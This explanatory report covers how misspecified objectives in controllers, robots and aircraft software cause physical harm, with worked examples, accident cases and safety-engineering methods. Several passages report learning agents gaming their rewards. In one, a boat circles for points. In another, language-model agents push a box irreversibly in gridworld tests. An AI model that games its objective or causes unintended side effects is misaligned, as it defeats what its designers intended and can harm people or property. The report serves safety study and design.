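# Physical and operational harm from misspecified objectives in control systems and robots

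## What a misspecified objective is and how it causes physical harm

Control systems and robots follow objectives that people write in advance. A thermostat holds a set temperature, a voltage regulator keeps the voltage in part of a power grid within a set range, and a driverless car's planning software balances progress along the route against comfort and distance from other vehicles. A misspecified objective differs from what its designers wanted in a way that changes which behaviour scores best. A machine with such an objective can hit someone or ruin the goods it handles even if it has no broken parts and no bugs in its code.

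Control engineers have dealt with badly chosen cost functions, set-points and requirements for decades. Machine-learning researchers came to the problem later. They face it because a program that learns by trial and error can find high-scoring behaviour that no engineer thought to forbid. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term, also called reward hacking, for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For instance, a boat in a racing game circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to how people specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

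Safety engineering distinguishes verification from validation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) defines verification as checking that a system meets its specification, and validation as checking that the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. A machine with a misspecified objective can pass verification but fail validation.

### Objectives, rewards and policies

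An objective, in the broad sense, is whatever designers build a system to achieve or optimise: a cost, a reward, a set-point or a ranked list of rules. The usual mathematical form comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. At each time step *t* the machine observes a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*. Over a run of *T* steps its total reward is

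$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t).$$

The formula *r* is the reward function. Learning means searching for the policy (a rule that picks an action in every situation) with the highest expected total reward. A classical controller typically minimises a sum of costs instead, which is equivalent because a cost is a negative reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small test worlds on grids of at most ten tiles by ten. The agent loses a point at every step and gains 50 on reaching a goal tile, so a run that reaches the goal on the eighth step totals 42.

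Unlike a reward, a constraint is a limit, such as a minimum distance from a pedestrian, that the system must obey no matter how much it could raise its score by breaking it.

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a robot that moves a mug across a room. The ideal specification is that the mug arrives in good time and nothing breaks. The design specification might be a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does, and it may be the first sign that the formula was wrong.

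Some differences between the written objective (the proxy) and the intended one are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as the proxy ranking some pair of behaviours in a different order from the intended objective. This report uses a slightly narrower definition that concerns the top of the ranking, where a strong optimiser ends up. Ranking two terrible driving styles in the wrong order does no damage if the car adopts neither.

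### A cold store that spoils its stock

Consider an invented controller for a refrigerated warehouse. Its designers want to save electricity and keep food near 5°C, and they write this cost for it to minimise:

cost = energy in kWh + 10 × (deviation of the mean temperature from 5°C)

The controller can choose between two schedules. Holding the store at 5°C all day uses 100 kWh, while alternating between 2°C and 8°C, with equal time at each, uses 80 kWh. The mean temperature is 5°C in both cases, so the deviation term is zero and the objective's value is 100 for the first schedule and 80 for the second. The controller picks the second because its value is lower. If the food warms and cools with the air and spoils above 7°C, this schedule spoils the stock.

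Giving temperature more weight does not help, because the deviation of the mean is zero under both schedules whatever the weight. The table compares some fixes.

| Written objective | Hold 5°C | Alternate 2°C and 8°C | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy + 10 × deviation of the mean | 100 | 80 | Alternate |
| Energy + 1,000 × deviation of the mean | 100 | 80 | Alternate |
| Energy + 10 × average deviation | 100 | 110 | Hold |
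| Energy + 5 × average deviation | 100 | 95 | Alternate |
| Original cost, with a limit of 7°C at all times | 100 | Not allowed | Hold |

Averaging the deviations, instead of taking the deviation of the average, captures the swings. The store is always 3°C off target, which adds a penalty of 30 at a weight of 10. But below a weight of about 6.7, the energy saving again exceeds the penalty, and a different electricity tariff or a more efficient compressor would shift that threshold without any change to the code.

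The limit on peak temperature has no such dependence. It rules out the 8°C schedule however much power that schedule saves. The controller may still let the temperature rise to 7°C if that saves power, which is harmless to this food, though a prudent engineer would set the limit at about 6°C to allow for thermometer error. The limit guards only against the harm that someone anticipated, so food that is damaged by cold would also need a minimum temperature.

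### Four faults

The simplest way to misspecify an objective is to leave something out. A cold store controller whose objective penalizes only energy use would switch off the compressors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a room contains many such objects, and listing them all may not be feasible.

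*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why optimisation makes such an omission worse. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, the robot's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force a trade-off between attributes. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can score higher by giving up a little of it to gain a little of something in the objective. If the process settles, every omitted attribute is therefore at its minimum. For a delivery robot rewarded only for speed, clearance from pedestrians could be one of those attributes. The severity of the result depends on how low the minimum is, and the paper accepts that the end state need not be a poor one. It also proves that a low enough minimum can make the loss arbitrarily large, provided that no attribute can increase or decrease without limit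 while people's overall utility stays above a given level.

Leike and colleagues deliberately left a side effect out of the reward in one of their grids. A box blocks the way to the goal, and an agent that takes the shorter route pushes the box to a place from which it cannot retrieve it. The visible reward covers only the steps and the goal. A hidden score also deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one in a corner. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reran these tests with agents built on language models. On the box task, they averaged 32.3 points of visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden score, a gap close to the full corner penalty. These agents were far more capable than those of 2017 but still pushed the box, as one would expect when nothing in their reward discouraged it.

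The original cold store has a different fault. Its objective includes a term for temperature, but that term stops tracking what the designers care about. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls this an ontological misspecification, in which the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. For example, a traffic planner might define congestion as long average commutes or as low average vehicle speed. The two usually move together, but a policy can raise average speed without shortening the average commute.

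Goodhart's law is the general form of this fault. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once policymakers use it for control. The familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later, through Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: selecting for a high proxy also selects for its errors; extreme values lie outside the region where the old relationship held; intervening on a system can break the causal link between proxy and goal; and other agents may game the measure. The cold store best fits the second mechanism, since mean temperature was a fair guide to the state of the food while the temperature stayed nearly steady. The law has exceptions, though. *The Strong, Weak and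 Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. When both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, raising the proxy continues to raise the goal, even as the correlation between them approaches zero. If the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of its variance, the goal rises on average by about 0.8 for every unit added to a high proxy threshold. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal, raising the proxy drives the expected goal to zero. So a proxy's record under light use is weak evidence of how it will behave under heavy optimisation, which depends a good deal on the distribution of its rare, large errors.

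An objective can also contain all the right quantities but weigh them wrongly. *Trajectory First* (2025) explains that a robot in training learns unsafe movements if the penalty for collisions is too low, and avoids all contact, including the contact its task requires, if the penalty is too high. When the researchers sharply raised the penalty in a button-pressing task, one existing training method produced policies that never touched the button. Designers who rank rules instead of weighting them can make the equivalent mistake by putting the rules in the wrong order. A car whose rules put staying in its lane above avoiding a collision will not swerve, even if the next lane is empty.

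Finally, an objective may measure the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Similarly, a cold store might run every compressor in the cheapest hour and overload a supply that it shares with its neighbours. The distinction between a narrow scope and a missing term is partly a matter of taste, since the neighbours' supply is also a missing term. Pan and colleagues have no separate category for omissions and classify a forgotten cost as an ontological fault. The labels are useful because they suggest different repairs: adding a term, changing the measurement, adjusting a weight or widening the scope.

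### The perfect-sensing test

Many machines cause harm even though their objective is sound. We can distinguish most of these cases from the ones above by asking whether the system would still have caused harm with perfect sensing, prediction and optimisation. Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguish a wrong objective, which leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from a correct one, which would produce good behaviour if the system had perfect beliefs.

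The cold store fails the test because, even with flawless thermometers, an exact thermal model and a solver that always finds the minimum, it will still alternate between 2°C and 8°C, and will do so more precisely than before.

Food can still spoil when the controller has the repaired objective, with the 7°C limit. Its sensing might be faulty, as when a thermometer beside the cooling fan reads 2°C low and a store at 8.5°C registers as 6.5°C. Its model of the world might be wrong, so that it predicts an open loading door will warm the room by one degree when the door warms it by four. Or its solver might run out of time and return a schedule that breaks the limit. In each case, perfect sensing, prediction or optimisation would prevent the harm, so the objective is not at fault.

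Weak optimisation can also hide a bad objective. A crude thermostat with the original cost function might never find the alternating schedule, and the food would not spoil. More generally, Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer one would stay closer to the intended outcome. Upgrading the solver can therefore cause damage that seems to be the upgrade's fault, even though the error had been in the cost function for years.

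Machines that learn can also fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner acquires the wrong goal from a correct reward. People often confuse this with misspecification. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the end of the level. The reward was correct because the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

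*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure in its title by two conditions. In a new situation, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, and its behaviour must fit a different goal. A robot that freezes or flails in unfamiliar surroundings does not qualify. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent earned a point for each apple, lost one for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained on 25-step runs almost always had monsters around them and learned to gather shields. In 200-step test runs, they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step runs had experienced periods without monsters, and behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps.

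The difference affects which repair will work. More varied training fixed the shield-gathering agents' behaviour, but correcting their reward could not have helped because it contained no error. A perfect optimiser of that reward would have switched to apples, so the perfect-sensing test does not class their failure as misspecification.

The test works better on simple cases than on real ones. Suppose the cold store has its 7°C limit, its thermometer reads one degree low, and the food sits at 7.5°C. Perfect sensing would have saved the food, but an engineer could fairly say that the limit should have been 6°C because all thermometers err. Proxies also often exist because sensing is poor or expensive. A warehouse that could cheaply inspect every pallet would have little use for a mean temperature. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can misspecify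 a goal and the learner can then misgeneralise it as well. It is sensible to follow *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) and trace an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction, rather than automatically blame the objective. That requires logs, design documents or a faithful simulation, which accident investigators may not have.

### Physical and operational harm

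Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The wording comes from a 1999 guide for writers of safety standards. The guide's 2014 edition, which the IADC Lexicon's *Harm* reproduces, drops the word "physical" and so leaves more room for injury to mental health. Here, physical harm has the older, narrower sense of injury, or damage to property or equipment. Operational harm also includes the loss of a service such as electricity, because a grid operator's objectives exist to prevent blackouts, and a blackout that hurts nobody and breaks nothing would fall outside the standard definition.

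The objectives in the cases that follow are also "without social content", meaning that they refer to quantities such as speeds, voltages and positions and do not classify or rank people. By contrast, Rudner and Toner describe a recruiting tool developed by Amazon that scored applicants by their likeness to people the company had hired before and marked down CVs containing words such as "women's". Its proxy was as faulty as the cold store's, but its output was a judgement about a person. The term refers to what an objective measures, not to who is harmed, and scholars dispute whether any objective is entirely without social content.

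## Flawed objectives and requirements in classical control, 1960–2019

### The purpose put into the machine

The best-known early warning about misspecified objectives is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He compared automatic machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

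Wiener's warning applied to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene in time. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". An off switch is not enough, because an operator who doesn't know that a process is going wrong has no reason to press it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand, because no signals report the position of the limbs.

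Wiener could point to existing learning machines. A draughts program adjusted the weights it gave to factors such as pieces won and mobility, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its own programmer. It remained clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy at every stage, although the usual piece values are a poor guide to who is winning on a nearly empty board. The cold store's mean temperature had the same weakness. Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games, since nobody could train it on real ones. If the rules of the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive.

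Wiener's examples were thought experiments and stories, and he documented no accidents. Control engineers supplied more concrete evidence over the following decades, beginning with the mathematics of optimal control.

### The quadratic cost

Optimal control needs a formula for what counts as good behaviour. The standard choice, which dates from around the time of Wiener's article, is a quadratic cost:

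$$J = \int_0^\infty \left( x^\top Q x + u^\top R u \right) dt.$$

Here *x* lists how far each quantity is from its desired value, and *u* lists the control actions, such as motor forces or rudder angles. The matrices *Q* and *R* hold the weights. A large *Q* penalizes errors heavily, and a large *R* does the same for control effort. Squaring means an error of two degrees is penalized four times as much as an error of one degree, so the controller allows small errors but acts strongly against large ones.

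A cart that must return to a mark shows the trade-off. Let *x* be its distance from the mark and *u* its commanded velocity, with a cost of *qx*² + *ru*² at each moment. The optimal speed towards the mark is √(*q*/*r*) times the distance, so only the ratio of the weights matters. If *q* equals *r*, a cart 10 cm away sets off at 10 cm per second and covers about 63% of the remaining distance every second. If *q* is 100 times *r*, it sets off at a metre per second and covers the same share in a tenth of a second.

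The formula is popular largely because, for a linear system, it yields a simple optimal controller, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in which each action is a weighted sum of the current errors. But few people can say how many square centimetres of error are worth one unit of squared velocity. Engineers therefore tend to adjust the weights in the cost function until the controlled system responds as they want, and researchers developed methods for picking weights that reproduce conventional design specifications. The cost function is then a proxy, tuned to meet requirements that it does not state.

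One of those real requirements is that the controller tolerate hardware that differs slightly from its model. A motor may deliver 3% more torque than its data sheet specifies, and an aircraft's control surfaces become more powerful as it speeds up. The quadratic cost has no term for such differences, but this turned out not to matter much for the LQR, which tolerates them anyway. In the single-input case, the system stays stable if the actuator's true strength is anything from half its nominal value upwards, without limit. It also tolerates 60 degrees of phase lag, which is a sixth of a cycle of delay at the critical frequency. These margins are a lucky by-product of the LQR's mathematics, and they depend on exact measurements of every quantity in *x*.

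### Doyle's two-state example

Real controllers seldom have exact measurements. The usual extension, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, adds a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the state from noisy sensors and a model of the system. The regulator then acts on the estimates as if they were true. When the model is right and the noise follows a bell curve, no other controller has a lower expected cost. However, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed stability margins.

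Doyle proved it with a counterexample small enough to work through by hand. The system has two states, one control input and one sensor:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The dots denote rates of change. Without control, both states grow exponentially. A random disturbance *w* of intensity σ acts on both states, and the sensor reading *y* is the first state plus noise *v* of intensity 1. The cost at each moment is *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*².

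The optimal controller has two gains. It multiplies the sum of the estimated states by

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}$$

and applies that much control in the opposite direction. Meanwhile, the filter corrects each estimate by

$$d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}$$

times the gap between the sensor reading and its prediction.

Now suppose that the actuator delivers *m* times the commanded action. The filter's model still has *m* = 1. Whether the system is stable depends on its characteristic polynomial, whose roots give the rates at which disturbances grow or die away. Stability requires every coefficient of that polynomial to be positive, and the constant one is

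$$1 + (1 - m)\,df.$$

When *m* is exactly 1, this expression equals 1 and the system is stable. The expression reaches zero when *m* = 1 + 1/(*df*), and an actuator stronger than that makes the system unstable. If the gains *d* and *f* are both large, the permitted error, 1/(*df*), is tiny.

| *q* and σ | Gains *f* and *d* | Excess actuator strength that removes stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% |
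| 60 | 10 | 1% |
| 9,996 | 102 | about 0.01% |

With *q* and σ at 60, an actuator 2% too strong makes a disturbance double about every 16 units of time until something breaks or saturates. An actuator about 7% too weak also destabilises the loop. Intuitively, the loop is sensitive because the constant coefficient is the difference between two large numbers, 1 + *df* and *m* × *df*. In the middle row these are 101 and 100, so a 1% error in the second can wipe out the difference.

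Designers had often reduced the penalty on control effort, or assumed more disturbance when designing the filter, as informal ways to make a controller less sensitive to modelling errors. In this example, either change shrinks the margin. Doyle added that examples with equally small margins are easy to construct for systems that are stable without control. Optimality for the stated objective is therefore no evidence of robustness, and designers have to check each design's margins themselves, though these examples don't show that a typical LQG controller is fragile.

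This failure could be classed as a modelling error or as a misspecified objective. The perfect-sensing test classes it as a modelling error, because the controller would have worked with a perfect model. But engineers know that actuators vary by a few per cent, and they would not knowingly choose a controller that fails at 1%. A written objective that included this variation would have ranked a different controller first. The thermometer that reads one degree low raised the same difficulty. It seems sensible to treat tolerance of ordinary errors as part of the intended objective, so a written objective that omits it is incomplete.

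### Putting robustness into the objective

Control theorists had warned since at least 1971 that optimal designs ignored uncertainty about the model. In robust control, which developed quickly after Doyle's paper, the designer specifies a family of possible systems instead of one model. *A condition for robust stabilizability* defines the goal as a single fixed controller that stabilises every member of the family.

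One common way to do this uses a quantity called *T*, which measures how strongly a signal at each frequency returns to the actuator after travelling round the feedback loop. If the peak size of *T* is below 1/ε, no proportional actuator error smaller than ε can destabilise the loop, even if the error changes with frequency. In the middle row of the table, the peak is 100, which corresponds to the 1% margin. With the same cost weights and perfect measurements of both states, it would be 1.25, which guarantees stability against errors of up to 80%. A designer can penalise a large peak in the objective or limit it with a constraint. H-infinity control, the best-known branch of the field, minimises such peaks directly.

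When an aeroplane accelerates, the higher air pressure makes all its control surfaces more effective at once. A controller that tolerates a change in any one loop can still fail when several change together, so later measures of robustness allow for simultaneous changes.

Doyle suggested an easier repair, in which the designer adds fictitious noise to the filter's model and accepts a filter that is no longer optimal. Where the noise enters matters a great deal. In the two-state example with *q* = 1, noise of intensity 1 that enters only at the actuator gives an upper margin of 8%. Raising the intensity to a million lets the actuator be about six times too strong, and raising it to a trillion lets it be 167 times too strong. The filter then reacts more to real sensor noise and so scores worse on the original cost function, as designs for a repaired objective normally do.

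Robust control still depends on which variations the designer includes in the family of systems. A controller that tolerates errors of up to 20% in actuator strength may fail if the actuator sticks, unless the family also covers that fault. But a very broad family can make the controller so cautious that it performs poorly on the actual machine.

### How many failures begin with the requirements

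Much control software follows requirements, such as opening a valve above a given pressure or cutting the engine on landing, rather than minimising an objective function. A wrong requirement has the same effect as a wrong objective function.

*Control*, a chapter of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes an industrial site that relied on its water supply for firefighting. A low-pressure alarm was meant to reveal any loss of supply so that staff could switch to another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm remained silent. Its sensor measured pressure correctly, but the designers wanted to know whether water was available.

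Estimates of how common such faults are often start from a study of 34 control-system incidents by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The 2003 edition of HSE's *Out of control* keeps the incident analysis from the 1995 first edition unchanged. The HSE classified each incident's primary cause by the stage of the system's life at which the error entered. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification accounted for 44%, changes after commissioning for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

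The HSE booklet is good evidence that specification errors cause real incidents, but weak evidence of their exact share. The sample is so small that, even if the HSE had drawn its incidents at random, 15 cases out of 34 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The HSE also did not aim for a random sample, because it wrote the booklet to raise awareness with cases that showed how obvious defects could have been prevented.

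In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) studied software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft during integration and system testing. Project records list 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, then what human mistake led to it, and then what flaw in the development process made that mistake likely.

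About half of the errors (52% on Voyager, 47% on Galileo) involved functions that were present but behaved incorrectly. Others involved missing operations, wrong values in conditions or limits, and faulty interaction between components. Wrong limits were particularly dangerous, as 73% of them were safety-related. Interface faults mostly came from poor communication between teams, especially between software developers and systems engineers. For the remaining types, the main human mistake was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in that group involved an unwritten requirement. Errors unrelated to safety came more often from the design stage.

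Testing caught these errors before flight, so Lutz's figures describe the mistakes of a fairly careful organisation rather than directly showing what causes accidents. They do explain why testing against the requirements misses so much: a test derived from a specification can't check for behaviour that the specification omits. Lutz recommended early hazard analysis, informal communication across team boundaries, and requirements for "defensive design", such as checking that input data are plausible. She also recommended formal specification languages, which give requirements a precise mathematical meaning. In later work at the laboratory, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) observed that engineers keep discovering requirements after a spacecraft is in use, which limits what even a very good initial specification can achieve.

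Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, argue that hindsight inflates the share of failures blamed on requirements. After any accident, an investigator can say that some requirement should have forbidden it, and by that reasoning every failure is a requirements failure. They also show that the figures depend heavily on how bugs are classified. Vinter analysed more than 1,000 bug reports from seven embedded-software projects and attributed 24% to requirements. Beizer, whose earlier work Vinter built on, attributed only 8% of more than 16,000 reports from US government projects to requirements. Beizer used several dozen categories and Vinter nine, and Johnson and Holloway think this explains the gap better than any difference in skill.

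| Study | Sample | Share traced to requirements |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | 34 industrial control incidents | 44% (inadequate specification) |
| Lutz | 209 safety-related errors in two spacecraft | Missing requirements in nearly half of the errors that involved recognising requirements |
| Vinter, cited by Johnson and Holloway | Over 1,000 bug reports | 24% |
| Beizer, cited by Johnson and Holloway | Over 16,000 bug reports | 8% |

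Johnson and Holloway give the HSE project's figures as 40% for requirements and 26% for hardware failures, which does not match the breakdown above. They also quote a colleague's remark that requirements errors cause over 90% of failures in safety-critical systems, "according to a JPL study that has become folklore". If that study is Lutz's, the 90% figure is badly wrong.

The main case is a Boeing 717 that lost its right engine about three and a half minutes after the pilots applied take-off power. The engine's electronic controller had two redundant channels, and both had failed. On one, unused memory held binary ones, some of which had flipped to zeros and caused checksum errors. On the other, heating and cooling had cracked solder joints. The manufacturer changed the memory pattern afterward. Blaming only a missing requirement about memory, however, would leave out the cracked solder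 and the fact that both channels used the same type of resistor and so shared its weakness.

The objection is a good reason to require that the engineers' written rule itself selected the harmful behaviour, not just that another requirement would have helped. Still, the older studies aren't the only evidence that omissions matter. A NASA analysis of 55 aerospace software failures attributed 40% to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements. None of the failures came from a compiler, programming language or operating system.

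### Warsaw, 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993. The crew expected wind shear, so they approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also landed with the right wing low to counter a crosswind, but by then the wind had largely become a tailwind.

The A320 has three main ways to slow down on a runway: wheel brakes, reversers that redirect engine thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so Airbus wrote logic to keep both locked until the aircraft had landed. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb, and all 223 people on board died. On the A320, the spoilers required either a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each main landing-gear leg or wheels turning faster than 72 knots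 on both sides. The reversers required the load on both legs. The pilots could not override these conditions.

At Warsaw the right gear touched down about 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later at about 1,525 metres. Until then neither condition held, so the spoilers and reversers stayed locked for about 750 metres of wet runway. The wheels also hydroplaned and were slow to spin up, which delayed the brakes further. The A320 left the end of the runway at about 72 knots, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

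The Polish investigation commission's 1994 report listed the crew's decisions in the changing wind first among the causes. It listed design features that limited the use of the braking systems as an additional cause, along with the operating manual's poor information about landing distances. A slower approach or a decision to go around might have prevented the accident without any change to the software.

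Under the rule as Airbus wrote it, perfect sensors would still have kept the spoilers locked for the same nine seconds. The sensor readings were correct: the left leg carried no load, and the wheels on both sides were not turning fast enough. The objective was to brake as soon as the aircraft was on the runway and never before, and the rule used leg load and wheel speed as proxies for being on the runway. A sensor that detected runway contact directly would have avoided the proxies, but it would also have needed a different rule. *Requirements Errors*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes mistakes about what people want, false assumptions about the world, and faulty reasoning about what the machine must do. Warsaw fits the second category, because the rule was based on the assumption that an aircraft on the ground would soon be pressing on both legs or spinning its wheels on both sides.

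A looser rule for detecting touchdown is not automatically safer. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a landing too early. When its legs deployed, the touchdown sensors sent brief false signals, which the requirements did not specifically mention. Investigators believe that the software stored one of these signals as a landing and shut down the engines when it began to use the sensor data 40 metres above the ground, so that the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. Perfect sensing would have saved the spacecraft, but the false signals were a foreseeable effect of unfolding the legs, and the requirements should have told the programmers to make the software ignore them. Asking whether perfect sensing would have prevented an accident can therefore identify the physical fault but miss an error in the requirements.

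### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, 189 on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. In both crashes, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

MCAS was meant only to give the control column the right feel. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings generate lift, which makes it easier for a pilot to pull the nose up further. But certification rules require the column to get heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS responded to a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the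 nose.

MCAS was originally designed to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when the angle of attack and acceleration were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed. Boeing removed the acceleration condition, which low-speed stalls would not meet, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. That left the angle of attack as the trigger, which MCAS read from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could act again five seconds after they stopped. Digital Engineering 24/7 (2019) cited a *New York Times* investigation in which current and former Boeing employees pointed to the decision to change the system as the fateful one.

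Boeing's safety case also assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted activation, begin to correct it within about three seconds, and use a pair of cutout switches if it continued. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. A real failure also produces a stall warning that shakes the column, and alerts that speed and altitude readings disagree. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised this omission in September 2019.

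On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the pilots, whose manuals did not describe the function, eventually lost control. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, turned off the electric trim and landed safely, so the response Boeing assumed was possible but not reliable. It was not sufficient on the Ethiopian flight, where the crew used the cutout switches but the aircraft was already flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They restored electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that those assumptions had made reliance on a single sensor look acceptable.

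With perfect sensing, MCAS would have stayed inactive on both flights. Its control rule, taken by itself, therefore passes the test that the Warsaw logic fails, and it would be misleading to present the MAX as a machine that correctly carried out a bad objective. The defect was in the requirements around the rule. Boeing wanted an aircraft that remains controllable after one small sensor fails, but the requirements for MCAS did not ensure this. MCAS and Doyle's regulator both worked as designed when their inputs or model were right, but their designers had not specified tolerance of ordinary faults. To correct this, the approved revision of MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack, and never moves the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot counter it with the column.

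Calling the 737 MAX crashes software failures can obscure their root causes. Prokop (2024) includes the aircraft in a NASA list of significant software failures, but defines the category by how a system behaved in operation and notes that the root causes may lie outside the software.

### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that accidents of this type require a different theory of safety. Traditional analysis looks for components that might fail. A fault tree, for instance, starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it, often with a probability for each. This suits valves and bearings, which wear out at measurable rates, but software doesn't wear out and does what its code specifies every time. Johnson and Holloway quote Leveson's view that most accidents involving software come from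 errors in the requirements specification. Reliability (performing the specified function) therefore differs from safety, and perfectly reliable software can be dangerous, as it was at Warsaw.

Leveson's alternative treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when the system as a whole fails to enforce some limit on behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. The system includes pilots, managers and regulators as well as machinery, because they too issue commands and depend on feedback. Each controller acts on a model of the process it controls, and many accidents occur when that model no longer matches reality. The Lion Air crew had no model of MCAS, and the A320's logic treated an aircraft on one wheel as airborne.

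System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard-analysis method that Leveson built on this theory, has four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, including every command and feedback signal. Third, they identify the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. Fourth, they look for scenarios that would bring about each unsafe command or cause the system to carry out a safe command badly. The third step always uses the same four prompts, which the table illustrates with the MCAS nose-down command.

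| Prompt | Example for the MCAS nose-down command |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command is hazardous | The aircraft nears a stall and the column becomes too light |
| Giving the command is hazardous | The angle of attack is normal and the nose drops |
| The timing or order is wrong | The command repeats just after the pilots have corrected the last one |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The stabiliser moves further than the pilots can counter with the column |

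The second row leads analysts to the single sensor without requiring them to estimate how often sensors fail. The third leads them to the repeated activations, which a list of component failures would omit because repetition was part of the design. The table is much easier to fill in after the crashes than before, and Johnson and Holloway warn about this kind of hindsight.

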